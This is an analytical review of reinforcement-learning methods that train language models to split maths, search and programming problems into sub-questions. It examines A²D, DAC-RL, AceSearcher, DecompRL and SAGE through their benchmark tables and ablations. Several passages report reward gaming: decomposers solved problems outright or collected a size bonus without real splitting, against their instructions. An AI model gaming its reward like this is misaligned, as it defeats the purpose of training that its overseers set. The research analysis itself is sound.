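$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\log p + H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The update treats the guided solutions as fixed data, so the entropy H(Q) can't change. A lower loss therefore means either a higher p or unguided successes that look more like the guided ones. The left-hand side is also the part of Xia and colleagues' hint reliance that depends on the bare problem. They reward hints that already have low reliance, whereas A²D lowers reliance by training the solver. Neither approach guarantees improvement on new problems. With only a few guided solutions per problem, the solver could lower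 the loss by memorising them.

### Results on eight mathematics benchmarks

Chen and colleagues trained four models and tested them without sub-questions on eight benchmarks. The most detailed comparison uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was also the proxy solver for the decomposer. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | A²D | A²D minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
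| AIME 2024 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 20.0 | +5.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 17.1 | +8.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.4 | +0.6 |
| BeyondAIME | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.6 | +1.3 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 73.3 | 75.6 | +2.3 |
| Minerva | 22.9 | 24.8 | 28.9 | +4.1 |
| OlymMATH-Easy | 4.8 | 4.6 | 8.4 | +3.8 |
| OlymMATH-Hard | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Average | 20.9 | 23.4 | 26.5 | +3.1 |

A²D improves on the starting model by 5.6 points, more than double GRPO's gain of 2.5. Extra sampling doesn't explain the difference, since doubling GRPO's rollouts barely changed its average. The doubled budget is a reasonable match for the solver's two groups of attempts in A²D, but it doesn't account for the computation used to train the decomposer, which requires k attempts by the proxy for every decomposition.

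More than half of A²D's advantage over GRPO comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year, so the 8.8-point gain on the 2025 exam amounts to 2.6 problems. The GRPO model solves about 2.5 problems per attempt at that exam, and the A²D model solves about 5.1. The gain on the 2024 exam is 1.5 problems. On the seven benchmarks other than AIME 2025, the average advantage is 2.3 points.

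The GRPO score on the 2025 paper also looks low. Liao and colleagues reached 13.5% with plain GRPO and Liang and colleagues reached 11.4%, both starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a similar initial score. A²D would be ahead of the 13.5% result by about one problem. The three groups used different training data and test settings, and Liao and colleagues reported their best checkpoint, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The GRPO scores on the 2024 paper were much closer, at 15.0% for Liao and colleagues, 13.5% for Liang and colleagues, and 15.0% for Chen and colleagues.

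On OlymMATH-Hard, the benchmark with the lowest scores, Chen and colleagues' main model does worse with A²D than with GRPO or no training. The differences are small, about one problem in a hundred, and A²D does slightly better than GRPO there on the other three models. Still, the main model's result doesn't support their claim that sub-questions help most on challenging tasks by extending the boundaries of the solver's ability. The cause could be the decomposer's reward, which provides no training signal on problems the proxy always fails.

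The other models gained less:

| Model | Start | GRPO | A²D | A²D minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.9 | 23.4 | 26.5 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 23.8 | 25.1 | 26.0 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.7 | 13.7 | 14.4 | +0.7 |

Differences of around one point can arise by chance. In *Teach to Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained each model three times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.8 points on a similar set of benchmarks. However, A²D scored higher than GRPO on all four models. It also added 2.0 and 1.0 points when Chen and colleagues replaced GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++. Chance alone would rarely favour A²D in all six comparisons, so the benefit is probably real, and one to three points is a fair estimate of its size.

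Several baselines that learn from stronger models did worse. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from a teacher lowered its average to 18.3%. LUFFY, which mixes a teacher's solutions into RLVR, reached 21.1%, and Scaf-GRPO, which adds a teacher's hints on problems the solver fails, reached 24.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfitted to solutions written in another model's style. A²D avoids this because its solver imitates only solutions it wrote itself.

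### What the gain depends on

The ablations, which leave out one part of the method at a time, use four of the benchmarks (both AIME exams, MATH-500 and Minerva). A²D averages 35.4% on these four benchmarks, and plain GRPO averages 30.4%.

Keeping the sub-questions in the prompt during imitation gives 31.0%, so almost all of the gain depends on removing them. This fits the explanation that the loss acts directly on the bare problem only when the sub-questions are removed.

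Liao and colleagues found the opposite. Keeping the hint gave 59.2% in their experiments, and removing it gave 56.5%. The two results concern different operations. Liao and colleagues removed the hint from the whole GRPO update, so the update also lowered the probability of failed attempts that the solver might never have written without a hint. In A²D, the GRPO update uses only unguided attempts, and the guided successes go into a separate imitation loss that excludes the failures.

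Imitating guided solutions can also lower accuracy. When Chen and colleagues dropped the threshold, and so used guided solutions on problems the solver could already handle, average accuracy was 32.1%. When they also went back to the ordinary prompt, it fell to 28.9%, which is worse than GRPO with no sub-questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 and Minerva ended slightly below that of the untrained model. They attribute this to a conflict between outside guidance and the model's own way of solving a problem. They didn't test the varied prompts with the threshold in place.

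In another run, the prompt always included the sub-questions, during both training and testing. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was ahead of A²D's for the first 100 updates but then stalled, while A²D's kept rising and overtook it, even though A²D's solver had no sub-questions at test time. Chen and colleagues think the solver came to rely on the sub-questions and explored less. The stall may also have happened because the sub-questions made more of the training problems easy enough for every attempt to succeed, which leaves GRPO no differences between attempts to learn from. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. When they gave several hints for each failed problem, the model improved faster at first but later declined, while with a single hint it improved more slowly but kept improving.

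As with the main result, much of this evidence comes from the AIME exams, which account for about 70% of the 4.4-point difference between keeping the sub-questions and removing them. That share amounts to fewer than four problems out of sixty.

Some obvious controls are missing. The solver might improve simply because it imitates its own rare successes on hard problems, whatever text helped to produce them. Because the threshold applies to the mean reward, some of the selected problems already have an unguided success. Training the solver to imitate those successes instead would show how much the sub-questions add. Another useful run would replace the sub-questions with a fixed tip, such as a reminder to identify the relevant theorem and set up equations. The school-club example is general enough that the fixed tip might do nearly as well. It's also unclear how much the solver gains from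 the decomposer's training, because Chen and colleagues compared trained and untrained decomposers only by giving their sub-questions to an untrained model.

### One decomposer for several solvers

Chen and colleagues trained only one decomposer, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the proxy, and used its sub-questions for all four solvers. They take the gains on the other three models as evidence that a decomposer needn't be trained separately for each solver. But those gains are smaller than the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and without a decomposer trained for, say, Llama-3.1-8B, we can't tell whether a better match would have helped. Sharing one decomposer also weakens the argument about self-improvement, because only in the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct run did the sub-questions come from the same model as the solver. For the two Llama models, they came from a different model with a much higher starting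 accuracy.

*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives older evidence that decomposition carries over between models. The researchers wanted to cut the cost of running a large model by giving part of its work to a small one. Splitting "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" into questions about each player's age requires only understanding the sentence, while answering it requires knowledge of the players, so they expected a small model to learn decomposition more easily than solving.

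They had GPT-3.5 write sub-questions and trained the smaller Vicuna-13B to reproduce them. They trained another Vicuna to reproduce GPT-3.5's answers. They then tested different pairings of decomposer and solver on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, and DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage of text. GSM8K scores are the percentage of correct answers, and DROP scores measure overlap with the reference answer.

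| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna, trained to decompose | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 |

The trained decomposer could replace GPT-3.5 on both DROP and GSM8K, but the trained solver couldn't. On DROP, the solver did worse than the untrained Vicuna, partly because it sometimes gave the answer to a sub-question as its final answer. The decomposer's result on GSM8K is less impressive, since the untrained Vicuna already decomposed those problems nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

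Wu and colleagues also tried keeping only the sub-questions that had led GPT-3.5 to the right answer. With GPT-3.5 as the solver, this raised the scores to 67.8 and 58.0, above those with GPT-3.5's own sub-questions. The filter is similar to A²D's quality reward, but they applied it only once, to a fixed set of examples. They suggested that future work use reinforcement learning on the solver's results, as A²D's first stage does.

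A decomposer trained on GSM8K scored 51.1 on DROP, compared with 55.7 for GPT-3.5's sub-questions and 47.1 for the untrained Vicuna's. One trained on DROP scored 63.2 on GSM8K, barely more than the untrained Vicuna. Training on one task therefore didn't hurt the decomposer on the other, but it helped much only on DROP. Solvers trained on one task and tested on the other fell sharply, to 8.0 on DROP and 11.3 on GSM8K.

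The same decomposer helped three different solvers. Replacing the untrained Vicuna's sub-questions with the decomposer's raised GSM8K scores by 2.0 points for a Vicuna solver, 9.5 for GPT-3.5 and 3.0 for GPT-4. On DROP, the gains were 6.8, 14.6 and 1.6, in the same order. GPT-3.5, the mid-strength solver, gained the most on both tasks, although Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker solvers gain more. Vicuna may make too many errors to use good sub-questions, and GPT-4 seldom needs them.

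This transfer may depend on sub-questions being loose and written in ordinary language. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a decomposer for a frozen model that has to write programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. The reward measures how well that particular model can recover the correct sub-program from each subgoal, so the decomposer needs retraining if the model changes.

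### Whether the two roles reinforce each other

In the procedure Chen and colleagues describe, the decomposer influences the solver but not the reverse, although they present the two as mutually reinforcing. The starting model, as the proxy, helps to train the decomposer, and the decomposer's sub-questions help to train the solver. The pseudocode in their appendix then returns the solver, with no further rounds in which the improved solver becomes the new proxy or the decomposer writes new sub-questions. As a result, nothing the solver learns can improve the sub-questions. In their conclusion, they leave adapting the decomposer as the solver improves to future work.

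The results suggest that one pass of training turned most of what the starting model could do with help and several tries into something it does reliably alone. With the trained decomposer's sub-questions and k attempts per problem, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, 18.3% on AIME 2025 and 30.7% on Minerva. After A²D, the solver scored 20.0%, 17.1% and 28.9% in a single attempt without sub-questions. The gap was larger on MATH-500, at 82.9% against 75.6%. If this reading is right, more training on the same sub-questions would bring little, and further progress would need a decomposer matched to the better solver.

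Wang and colleagues have since tested the missing feedback, though with hints that a model draws from reference solutions. They trained Qwen3-8B and measured its average accuracy on nine benchmarks without hints. Plain GRPO reached 47.6%. Training with fixed hints from the starting model gave 48.1%, and fixed hints from a larger model gave 48.8%. Accuracy rose to 50.2% when the solver wrote new hints as it improved, and to 53.8% when it was also rewarded for writing hints that helped.

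Going by these figures, the feedback adds considerably more than the fixed hints do. A²D is closest to the fixed version, although its decomposer did learn from the proxy's results beforehand. The comparison can't show that feedback would help as much with sub-questions, because a decomposer has no reference solutions to draw on.

Evidence also suggests that learning one job does little for the other. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions with the decomposer's sub-questions added, and it averaged 17.7%, against 18.3% when trained on the solutions alone. They describe decomposing a problem and solving it as dissimilar abilities. Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they used their trained decomposer as a solver. It scored 6.0% on GSM8K, while an untrained Vicuna given the same sub-questions scored 28.4%. On DROP, the decomposer scored 7.9 and the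 untrained Vicuna 26.6. They had trained the decomposer only to write sub-questions, so it may have stopped producing answers at all.

A²D avoids this damage by keeping the two roles in separate copies of the model, but practice at decomposing then can't improve the solver's weights. Liang and colleagues instead trained both roles at once in a single set of weights.

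## Training both roles at once in one set of weights

If the decomposer and the solver share weights, every update to one also changes the other. Practice at splitting problems might make the model a better solver. The decomposer can also adapt as the solver improves, which A²D's single pass doesn't allow. But the model can also earn the reward by solving problems directly instead of splitting them.

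### Two rewards for one model

Liang and colleagues call their method DAC-RL, short for divide-and-conquer reinforcement learning. It handles each training problem as follows:

1. The model writes four separate lists of sub-questions. Its prompt asks for more than three per list and forbids solving the problem.
2. For each list, the model writes eight solutions, 32 in total. The prompt contains the problem and the list, and asks for answers to the sub-questions in order before the final answer.
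3. A solution earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
4. A list earns 0 if it breaks the format or has fewer than three sub-questions. It also earns 0 if all eight of its solutions fail while a solution from another list succeeds. In every other case it earns 1.
5. A GRPO update on the lists and the solutions changes the single set of weights.

One of their examples is to find a + b + c given 5/a = b + c, 10/b = c + a and 13/c = a + b. The sub-questions are to rewrite the equations as an algebraic system, simplify it with a substitution, solve it, recover a, b and c, and add them up. Like A²D's sub-questions about school clubs, these would suit many other problems. The solver still has to work out that clearing the fractions gives simple equations in the products ab, bc and ca.

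As in A²D, the decomposer learns about splitting only from problems where some lists lead to a correct answer and others don't. The rewards also depend heavily on luck. If each solution had a 5% chance of success whatever the sub-questions, the four lists would still earn different rewards on about 79% of visits. These random differences average out over many problems, but they slow down learning.

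Liang and colleagues first rewarded each list of subproblems by the average accuracy of its solutions, but the decomposer began to solve the problems itself. Asked to add 53.463 to 12.9873 and round to the nearest thousandth, it wrote five "subproblems" that carried out the addition and rounding and gave the answer, 66.450. Chen and colleagues saw the same thing with their pass@1 reward, and both groups switched to a reward that requires only one success among several attempts.

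### Why the sub-questions disappear

The minimum of three sub-questions was essential. Without it, the lists stopped containing anything useful as training went on, and the solver went back to solving problems directly. The reward allows this because it compares the lists only with one another, never with an attempt that has no sub-questions. An empty list earns 1 whenever the solver finds a correct answer by itself in eight tries. If the solver fails, the empty list still earns 1 when every other list fails too.

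At the start of training, the solver would often do better with an empty list of sub-questions than with a real one. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 5.6% on four competition benchmarks when it reasoned step by step, but 0.4% when it used its own sub-questions. If every problem had these average success rates, eight attempts would include a correct one 37% of the time without sub-questions and 3% of the time with them. The reward would then favour lists that give the solver little or no guidance. Sharing weights may speed up the shift towards such lists, since they also give the solver more practice at working without help.

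Requiring three sub-questions prevents an empty list, but the sub-questions can still be useless, and the solver can ignore them. In a run on hard problems, the share of solutions that explicitly answered every sub-question fell from 72.1% before training to 42.6% after it. The check searches for labels such as "subproblem 1", so some solutions may have used the sub-questions without naming them.

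Liang and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct solutions that included the labels. The share of solutions with labels rose to 92.1%, but average accuracy was only 45.2%, compared with 51.3% without the rule and 40.7% before training. They attribute the lower accuracy to strict formats, which they say generally hurt performance. The sub-questions may also work better as a loose outline than as steps to complete, or much of the gain from training may have little to do with them.

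### Gains over a baseline that got worse

The main experiments train two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and test them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BeyondAIME and HMMT 2025, a student competition. Unlike A²D's solver, a DAC-RL model also writes and uses sub-questions at test time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | |
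| Untrained, step by step | 5.6 | 24.1 |
| Untrained, with sub-questions | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary RL | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| DAC-RL | 10.4 | 30.4 |
| **Qwen3-4B-Instruct** | | |
| Untrained, step by step | 42.7 | 72.1 |
| Untrained, with sub-questions | 40.2 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary RL | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| DAC-RL | 46.1 | 75.3 |
| **Qwen3-4B-Instruct, hard problems only** | | |
| Ordinary RL | 49.9 | 76.9 |
| DAC-RL | 51.3 | 81.6 |

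The paper's headline result is that DAC-RL beat ordinary RL by 8.6 points at pass@1 on Qwen3-4B. DAC-RL raised the model's accuracy by 3.4 points, and the other 5.2 points of the margin come from ordinary RL lowering it. More than half of the margin comes from AIME 2024, where ordinary RL took the model from 62.6% to 45.9%. At pass@32 the margin was 6.3 points, because DAC-RL raised accuracy by 3.2 points and ordinary RL lowered it by 3.1.

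Step-by-step reasoning evidently had room to improve, although Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's earlier training had largely exhausted its potential. Ordinary RL reached 49.9% in their run on hard problems, which used only the 3,700 or so problems that the untrained model solved less than half the time and raised the limit on solution length in training from 8,192 tokens to 16,384. The test also allowed longer solutions, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 42.7%. The shorter limit may have hurt ordinary RL in the main run by cutting off long solutions before they reached an answer.

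The hard-problem run is also the fairest comparison, because ordinary RL got the same 32 attempts per problem. DAC-RL's lead shrinks to 1.4 points at pass@1 but is still 4.7 at pass@32. Most of the pass@32 lead comes from HMMT 2025, where DAC-RL is ahead by 10.9 points, or about three problems, and from AIME 2024, where it is ahead by 6.8 points, or about two problems. The methods are nearly level on the other two benchmarks. DAC-RL also produced shorter solutions in this run, and the length limit cut off fewer of them, which could account for part of its lead.

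Both kinds of training improved Qwen2.5-7B, so DAC-RL's margins of 2.2 and 3.4 points don't depend on a failing baseline. Overall, the evidence supports a gain of one or two points over ordinary RL at pass@1 and three to five points at pass@32.

The larger gain at pass@32 may come more from the variety of the sub-questions than from their quality. In another test, Liang and colleagues gave the trained model 1,024 attempts per problem and varied how many lists of sub-questions it wrote. On HMMT 2025, ordinary attempts solved 75.4% of the problems at least once. One list with 1,024 solutions solved 75.6%, eight lists with 128 solutions each solved 89.7%, and a separate list for every solution solved 82.2%. The results are erratic, but on all three sets of problems a single list was at best barely better than ordinary sampling. Eight paraphrases of the problem might vary the attempts in a similar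 way, but nobody has tested that.

### Whether the training carries over

Liang and colleagues tested whether the model keeps DAC-RL's advantage when it works without sub-questions. They first had Qwen3-4B attempt each training problem step by step. They then used DAC-RL on the problems it solved less than a quarter of the time and ordinary RL on the rest. When tested step by step, the resulting model scored more than ten points higher than one trained only with ordinary RL, even though it had done less step-by-step training.

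However, the baseline again did not improve with training, and the graph's scale ends near 44%, only slightly above the untrained model's 42.7%. Much of the ten-point difference therefore probably reflects damage that the mixed training avoided. A run that left out the hardest problems would show whether training on them with sub-questions helped.

To test transfer to other subjects as well, they first trained Qwen3-4B on solutions to 3,000 problems by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, half of them worked step by step and half with sub-questions. They then trained one copy with ordinary RL and another with DAC-RL, using only mathematics problems. In mathematics, the DAC-RL copy scored 1.3 points higher at pass@1 and 2.4 points higher at pass@32. Before this stage, the model had already scored 3.0 and 1.4 points higher with sub-questions than without, so RL narrowed the lead at pass@1 and widened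 it at pass@32.

Outside mathematics, the DAC-RL model averaged 62.2% on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.1% for the other model. It scored higher on all four programming tests, by 1.8 to 8.6 points, and on five of six tests of general knowledge and reasoning. It scored 5.8 points lower on the sixth, HellaSwag, which makes sense because choosing the right continuation of a passage leaves little to split up.

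The biggest gain, from 13.9% to 27.5%, was on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Many of these have only a few possible answers, so 13.9% is suspiciously low. The test accepted only exact matches with the stored answer, and the model trained by ordinary RL may often have failed to put its answers in the expected form. The results also omit the model's scores before reinforcement learning. Since ordinary RL had already damaged Qwen3-4B once, DAC-RL's average lead of five points over ordinary RL can't show how much DAC-RL improved the original model.

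### Splitting questions for a search engine

Decomposition is more obviously useful when the model needs to look things up. In *AceSearcher*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to split a question, search for documents on each part and answer from what it found. One test question names two films, *The Silver Treasure* and *Taxi to Paradise*, and asks which one's director has the later date of birth. The model writes sub-questions about who directed each film, then about when "the director of #1" and "the director of #2" were born, where the numbers stand for earlier answers. A single search on the original question may not find the directors' biographies, because the question doesn't name the directors. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, searching with sub-questions found the answer in the top ten passages up to 25% more often.

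Training has two stages. The first is supervised, on about 180,000 examples from existing datasets. Some 132,000 of them practise answering from a given text and 39,000 show worked reasoning, while only 9,600 show how to split a question. The second stage uses 49,000 questions for which the model sees only the final answer:

1. The model writes three decompositions of a question, and answers the question four times with each.
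2. An attempt earns 1 if the final answer exactly matches the stored one and the output has the right format.
3. The decompositions with the highest and lowest average reward form a pair. The best and worst attempts supply similar pairs for the solver's intermediate and final answers. Ties drop out.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, makes the preferred member of each pair more likely relative to the other.
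5. The updated model produces fresh pairs for a second round. A third round added little.

The decomposer's reward here is average accuracy, which led DAC-RL's decomposer to write out solutions. Xu and colleagues report no such failure. One likely reason is that the decomposer is given no documents when it splits a search question, so it often couldn't reveal the answer. It also begins with thousands of examples of proper sub-questions. Xu and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to an ideal set of parameters, but they assume that training starts near those parameters and that the objective is well behaved in that region, so the proof can't rule out a collapse like the one in DAC-RL.

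The trained models had 1.5, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On six tests of multi-step question answering and fact checking, they averaged 49.4%, 59.6%, 60.1% and 60.7% exact matches, respectively. The largest scored 7.6 points higher than Search-o1, the best 32-billion-parameter competitor with results on all six tests, and 3.4 points higher than a search method that prompts GPT-4o with examples. On questions about financial documents, it scored 66.1%, close to the 66.4% of DeepSeek-V3, which has over twenty times as many parameters. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of decomposition from that of the training data, because the competitors had learned from other datasets or had no task-specific training.

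Ablations on the 8-billion-parameter model say more about the two roles:

| Version | Search and fact checking | Financial documents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.6 | 59.0 |
| Untrained model as decomposer | 55.3 | 56.6 |
| Untrained model as solver | 40.9 | 52.4 |
| No reinforcement stage | 56.2 | 52.3 |
| No supervised stage | 47.6 | 48.0 |

Xu and colleagues take the second and third rows as evidence that the roles complement each other. Replacing the decomposer lowers performance on the search tasks by 4.3 points, and replacing the solver lowers it by 18.7. Both trained roles are clearly useful, but because the replacements happen after training, they can't show whether training the same weights to decompose made the solver better. Testing that would require removing the 9,600 decomposition examples from the supervised stage and keeping everything else, and none of the paper's tests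 of the data mixture does this.

### Programs assembled from separately written parts

Decomposition can turn a few parts of a computer program into a huge number of complete solutions, which it can't do with a mathematical argument. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposer to split a programming problem into functions, giving each a name, input and output types, and a description. A second role, the implementer, then writes each function several times without seeing the code for the others.

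Any version of one function can be combined with any versions of the others. With n functions and k versions of each, nk + 1 calls to the model produce kⁿ programs. With eight versions of each, three functions take 25 calls and give 512 programs, while six functions take 49 calls and give 262,144. In training, the method tests up to about a thousand combinations per decomposition, and a program receives a reward of 1 if it passes every test.

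If a fraction p of the tested programs pass, their combined value is

$$u(p)=\beta\log\!\left(p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p\right)$$

where β sets the balance between rewarding the average program and rewarding the best one. With β = 0.07, the value Decugis and colleagues chose for Qwen2.5-7B, one working program among 512 is worth 0.56, and 256 working programs are worth 0.95. Most of the reward is therefore for finding any solution at all, much as with the pass@k reward in A²D. A decomposition gets credit for the difference between the value of all the programs for a problem and the value without the programs built on it. Each version of a function gets credit in the same way.

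This works well if a program passes when all its parts are correct and fails otherwise. The results fitted that pattern in 17 of the 20 decompositions checked, all of which had led to at least one working program.

The gains appear only with heavy sampling. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems (from recent programming contests) that Qwen2.5-7B solved within a given number of generated tokens. "Pass@8 training" is ordinary RL that rewards the model when at least one of eight attempts is right.

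| Tokens per problem | Untrained | GRPO | Pass@8 training | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16 | 29 | 27 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 32 | 31 | 25 |
| 50,000 | 30 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 40 | 41 | 44 |
| 500,000 | 39 | 44 | 46 | 48 |

DecompRL is well behind GRPO at 10,000 tokens but ahead from 50,000 onward. At 100,000 tokens, it leads the best alternative by three percentage points, or about eight of the 279 problems. It does worse than the untrained model on the easy problems.

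Decomposition can also test far more programs than GRPO with the same number of tokens. A decomposition with all its functions takes about 4,000 tokens, so 100,000 tokens are enough for 25 of them, and the evaluation tests up to 4,096 programs for each. That allows up to about 100,000 programs, compared with fewer than 200 for GRPO. A problem counts as solved if any program passes the hidden tests, so the result shows that the search found a solution, but someone without those tests would still have to identify which program is correct.

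For 512 programs, DecompRL uses about a fiftieth as many tokens as ordinary sampling. But running the programs also takes time, so without parallelism the total time falls only from about 14,000 seconds to 11,900. With parallel hardware, Decugis and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 3.6 times.

### Shrinking decompositions without shared weights

DecompRL keeps the decomposer and the implementer in separate copies of the model and trains them in turn, with one fixed while the other learns. When Decugis and colleagues trained both at once on a 32-billion-parameter model, its outputs lost their variety. They blame this partly on the imbalance between the roles, since the implementer produces many samples for each decomposition. But simultaneous training doesn't always cause this problem. DAC-RL has a similar imbalance, with eight solutions for every list, and its outputs stayed more varied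 than those of ordinary RL.

Even with separate copies of the model, DecompRL's decompositions shrank during training. A decomposition with one function is ordinary programming, so this is the same tendency that removed the sub-questions from DAC-RL, and sharing weights can't be its only cause. In both methods the reward depends on the complete solution, and writing a single function avoids the risk that separately written functions may not fit together. But a single function leaves nothing to recombine, and among the models that Decugis and colleagues compared, those with larger decompositions gained most from extra sampling.

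The researchers tried adding a bonus for larger decompositions, but the model learned to collect it without splitting the problem usefully. They also suggest lowering β to delay the shrinkage, but report elsewhere in the paper that a lower β speeds it up.

The number of functions in a decomposition is a poor guide to how much the problem has been split. For example, the trained Qwen2.5-7B listed six functions for the problem of finding the smallest number, at least as large as n, whose binary digits are all 1. One is a placeholder for "any additional logic", and another counts binary digits, a count the main function never uses. The decomposer also wrote the code of the main function, which subtracts 1 from a power of two, despite instructions to leave every function empty. It had therefore done most of the solving, much as in the addition example from DAC-RL.

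### Evidence that one role improves the other

Of the three projects, DecompRL comes closest to training the roles separately and comparing the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, training only the decomposer did as well as training both, measured by pass@10 on a set of contest problems. Training the implementer afterward produced some of the best versions, but the differences were within the normal variation between runs. Decugis and colleagues report that training each role did raise the solve rate when the search budget was larger.

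They also paired decomposers and implementers from separate runs, in which each had learned alongside an untrained partner. The best pair was a decomposer after 21,000 training steps and an implementer after only 3,000. They see this as a sign that joint optimisation matters, but neither model in the pair had adapted to the other. A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that the decomposer needed a lot of training and the implementer only a little. In AceSearcher the solver's training mattered far more than the decomposer's, so which role limits performance seems to depend on the task.

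DAC-RL is the only one of the three that trains both roles on each problem in a single update, and its experiments never switch off one role's training. The mixed run shows at most that practice at solving with sub-questions helps the model solve without them. Both are the solver's tasks, so the run doesn't test whether learning to write better sub-questions contributed. The comparison at 32 attempts per problem rules out the number of attempts as an explanation, but not the variety of the prompts.

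The missing control is a run that does all the same sampling and omits the decomposer's update. The model would still write four lists and 32 solutions for every problem, but it would learn only from the solutions. The code that Liang and colleagues released has a switch for exactly this, which they recommend for ablations, but their paper gives no results from it. Because the weights are shared, training on solutions would still change the lists somewhat, so a full test needs a few more runs:

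| Run, all with four lists and 32 solutions per problem | What full DAC-RL's lead over it would show |
|---|---|
| Learn from solutions only; the current model writes the lists | The benefit of training the decomposer |
| Learn from solutions only; the starting model writes the lists | The benefit of new lists and decomposer training together |
| Train the decomposer and solver in separate copies | The benefit of sharing weights |

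Each solver should then be tested on the same problems twice, once without sub-questions and once with a fixed set written in advance. If full DAC-RL were ahead only when it used its own sub-questions, the decomposer would have improved but not the solver. If it were ahead without any sub-questions, training the decomposer would have made the model better at solving.

Wang and colleagues published the closest comparison to the first of these runs. When they also rewarded their solver for writing useful hints, it became more accurate at solving problems without hints. This is the best evidence so far that training one role can help the other, but their model drew its hints from reference solutions.

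## Training with hints drawn from a known solution

In A²D and DAC-RL, a model writes the sub-questions from the problem alone. A model that first reads a worked solution can write a hint about a step it would not have found on its own, and many mathematics training sets include worked solutions. But using them makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model's own ability.

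### A hint only when every attempt fails

Liao and colleagues call their method SAGE, short for self-hint aligned GRPO with privileged supervision. ("Privileged" information is anything the model sees in training but not at test time.) One visit to a problem goes like this:

1. The model makes a group of attempts without a hint.
2. If at least one is correct, the group goes into an ordinary GRPO update and the visit ends.
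3. If they all fail, the model reads the reference solution and writes a level 1 hint, which points to the key concept or approach. It then makes a new group of attempts with the hint in the prompt.
4. If these fail too, it tries a level 2 hint, which gives more direction on the method, and then a level 3 hint, which gives substantial guidance but never the final answer.
5. The update uses the first group that contains a success, with the hint still in the prompt. If even level 3 fails, the problem contributes nothing on this visit.

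The hardest problems therefore take four groups of attempts instead of one. On Qwen2.5-7B, training took 2.3 times as long as GRPO, or about 58 hours instead of 25. A faster version, SAGE-Light, takes 1.2 times as long as GRPO. It generates one group of attempts each time it visits a problem, and raises the problem's hint level by one if the success rate was below 35% on the previous pass through the training set.

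The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks without hints. The last column is for a model fine-tuned to imitate the reference solutions.

| Model | Start | GRPO | SAGE-Light | SAGE | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 41.5 |

SAGE beats GRPO by 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points. Almost all of the gain on Qwen3-4B comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.1%, a difference of about two problems. The average gain on the other five benchmarks is 0.2 points. No GRPO run trained for as long as SAGE did. SAGE-Light is the fairer comparison on training time, and it beats GRPO by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points.

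All the reinforcement learning scores are somewhat too high, because Liao and colleagues tested each run every 50 updates for 500 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. If the ten checkpoints' averages were independent, the best would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, but neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real gap is smaller. GRPO's scores are inflated in the same way, so the comparison with GRPO is less affected than the absolute scores. But choosing the best checkpoint still favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates more, and it hides any decline late in training.

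SAGE also lowered the share of training problems that never produced a correct attempt, from 40.2% to 30.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 10.3% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.3% to 1.0% for Qwen3-4B. These figures count successes with a hint, so they measure how many problems supplied a training signal. The model may still be unable to solve many of those problems alone. Llama's 30% is surprisingly high, given that a level 3 hint can contain most of the working. For many of the remaining problems, the model apparently couldn't write a usable hint or couldn't follow one.

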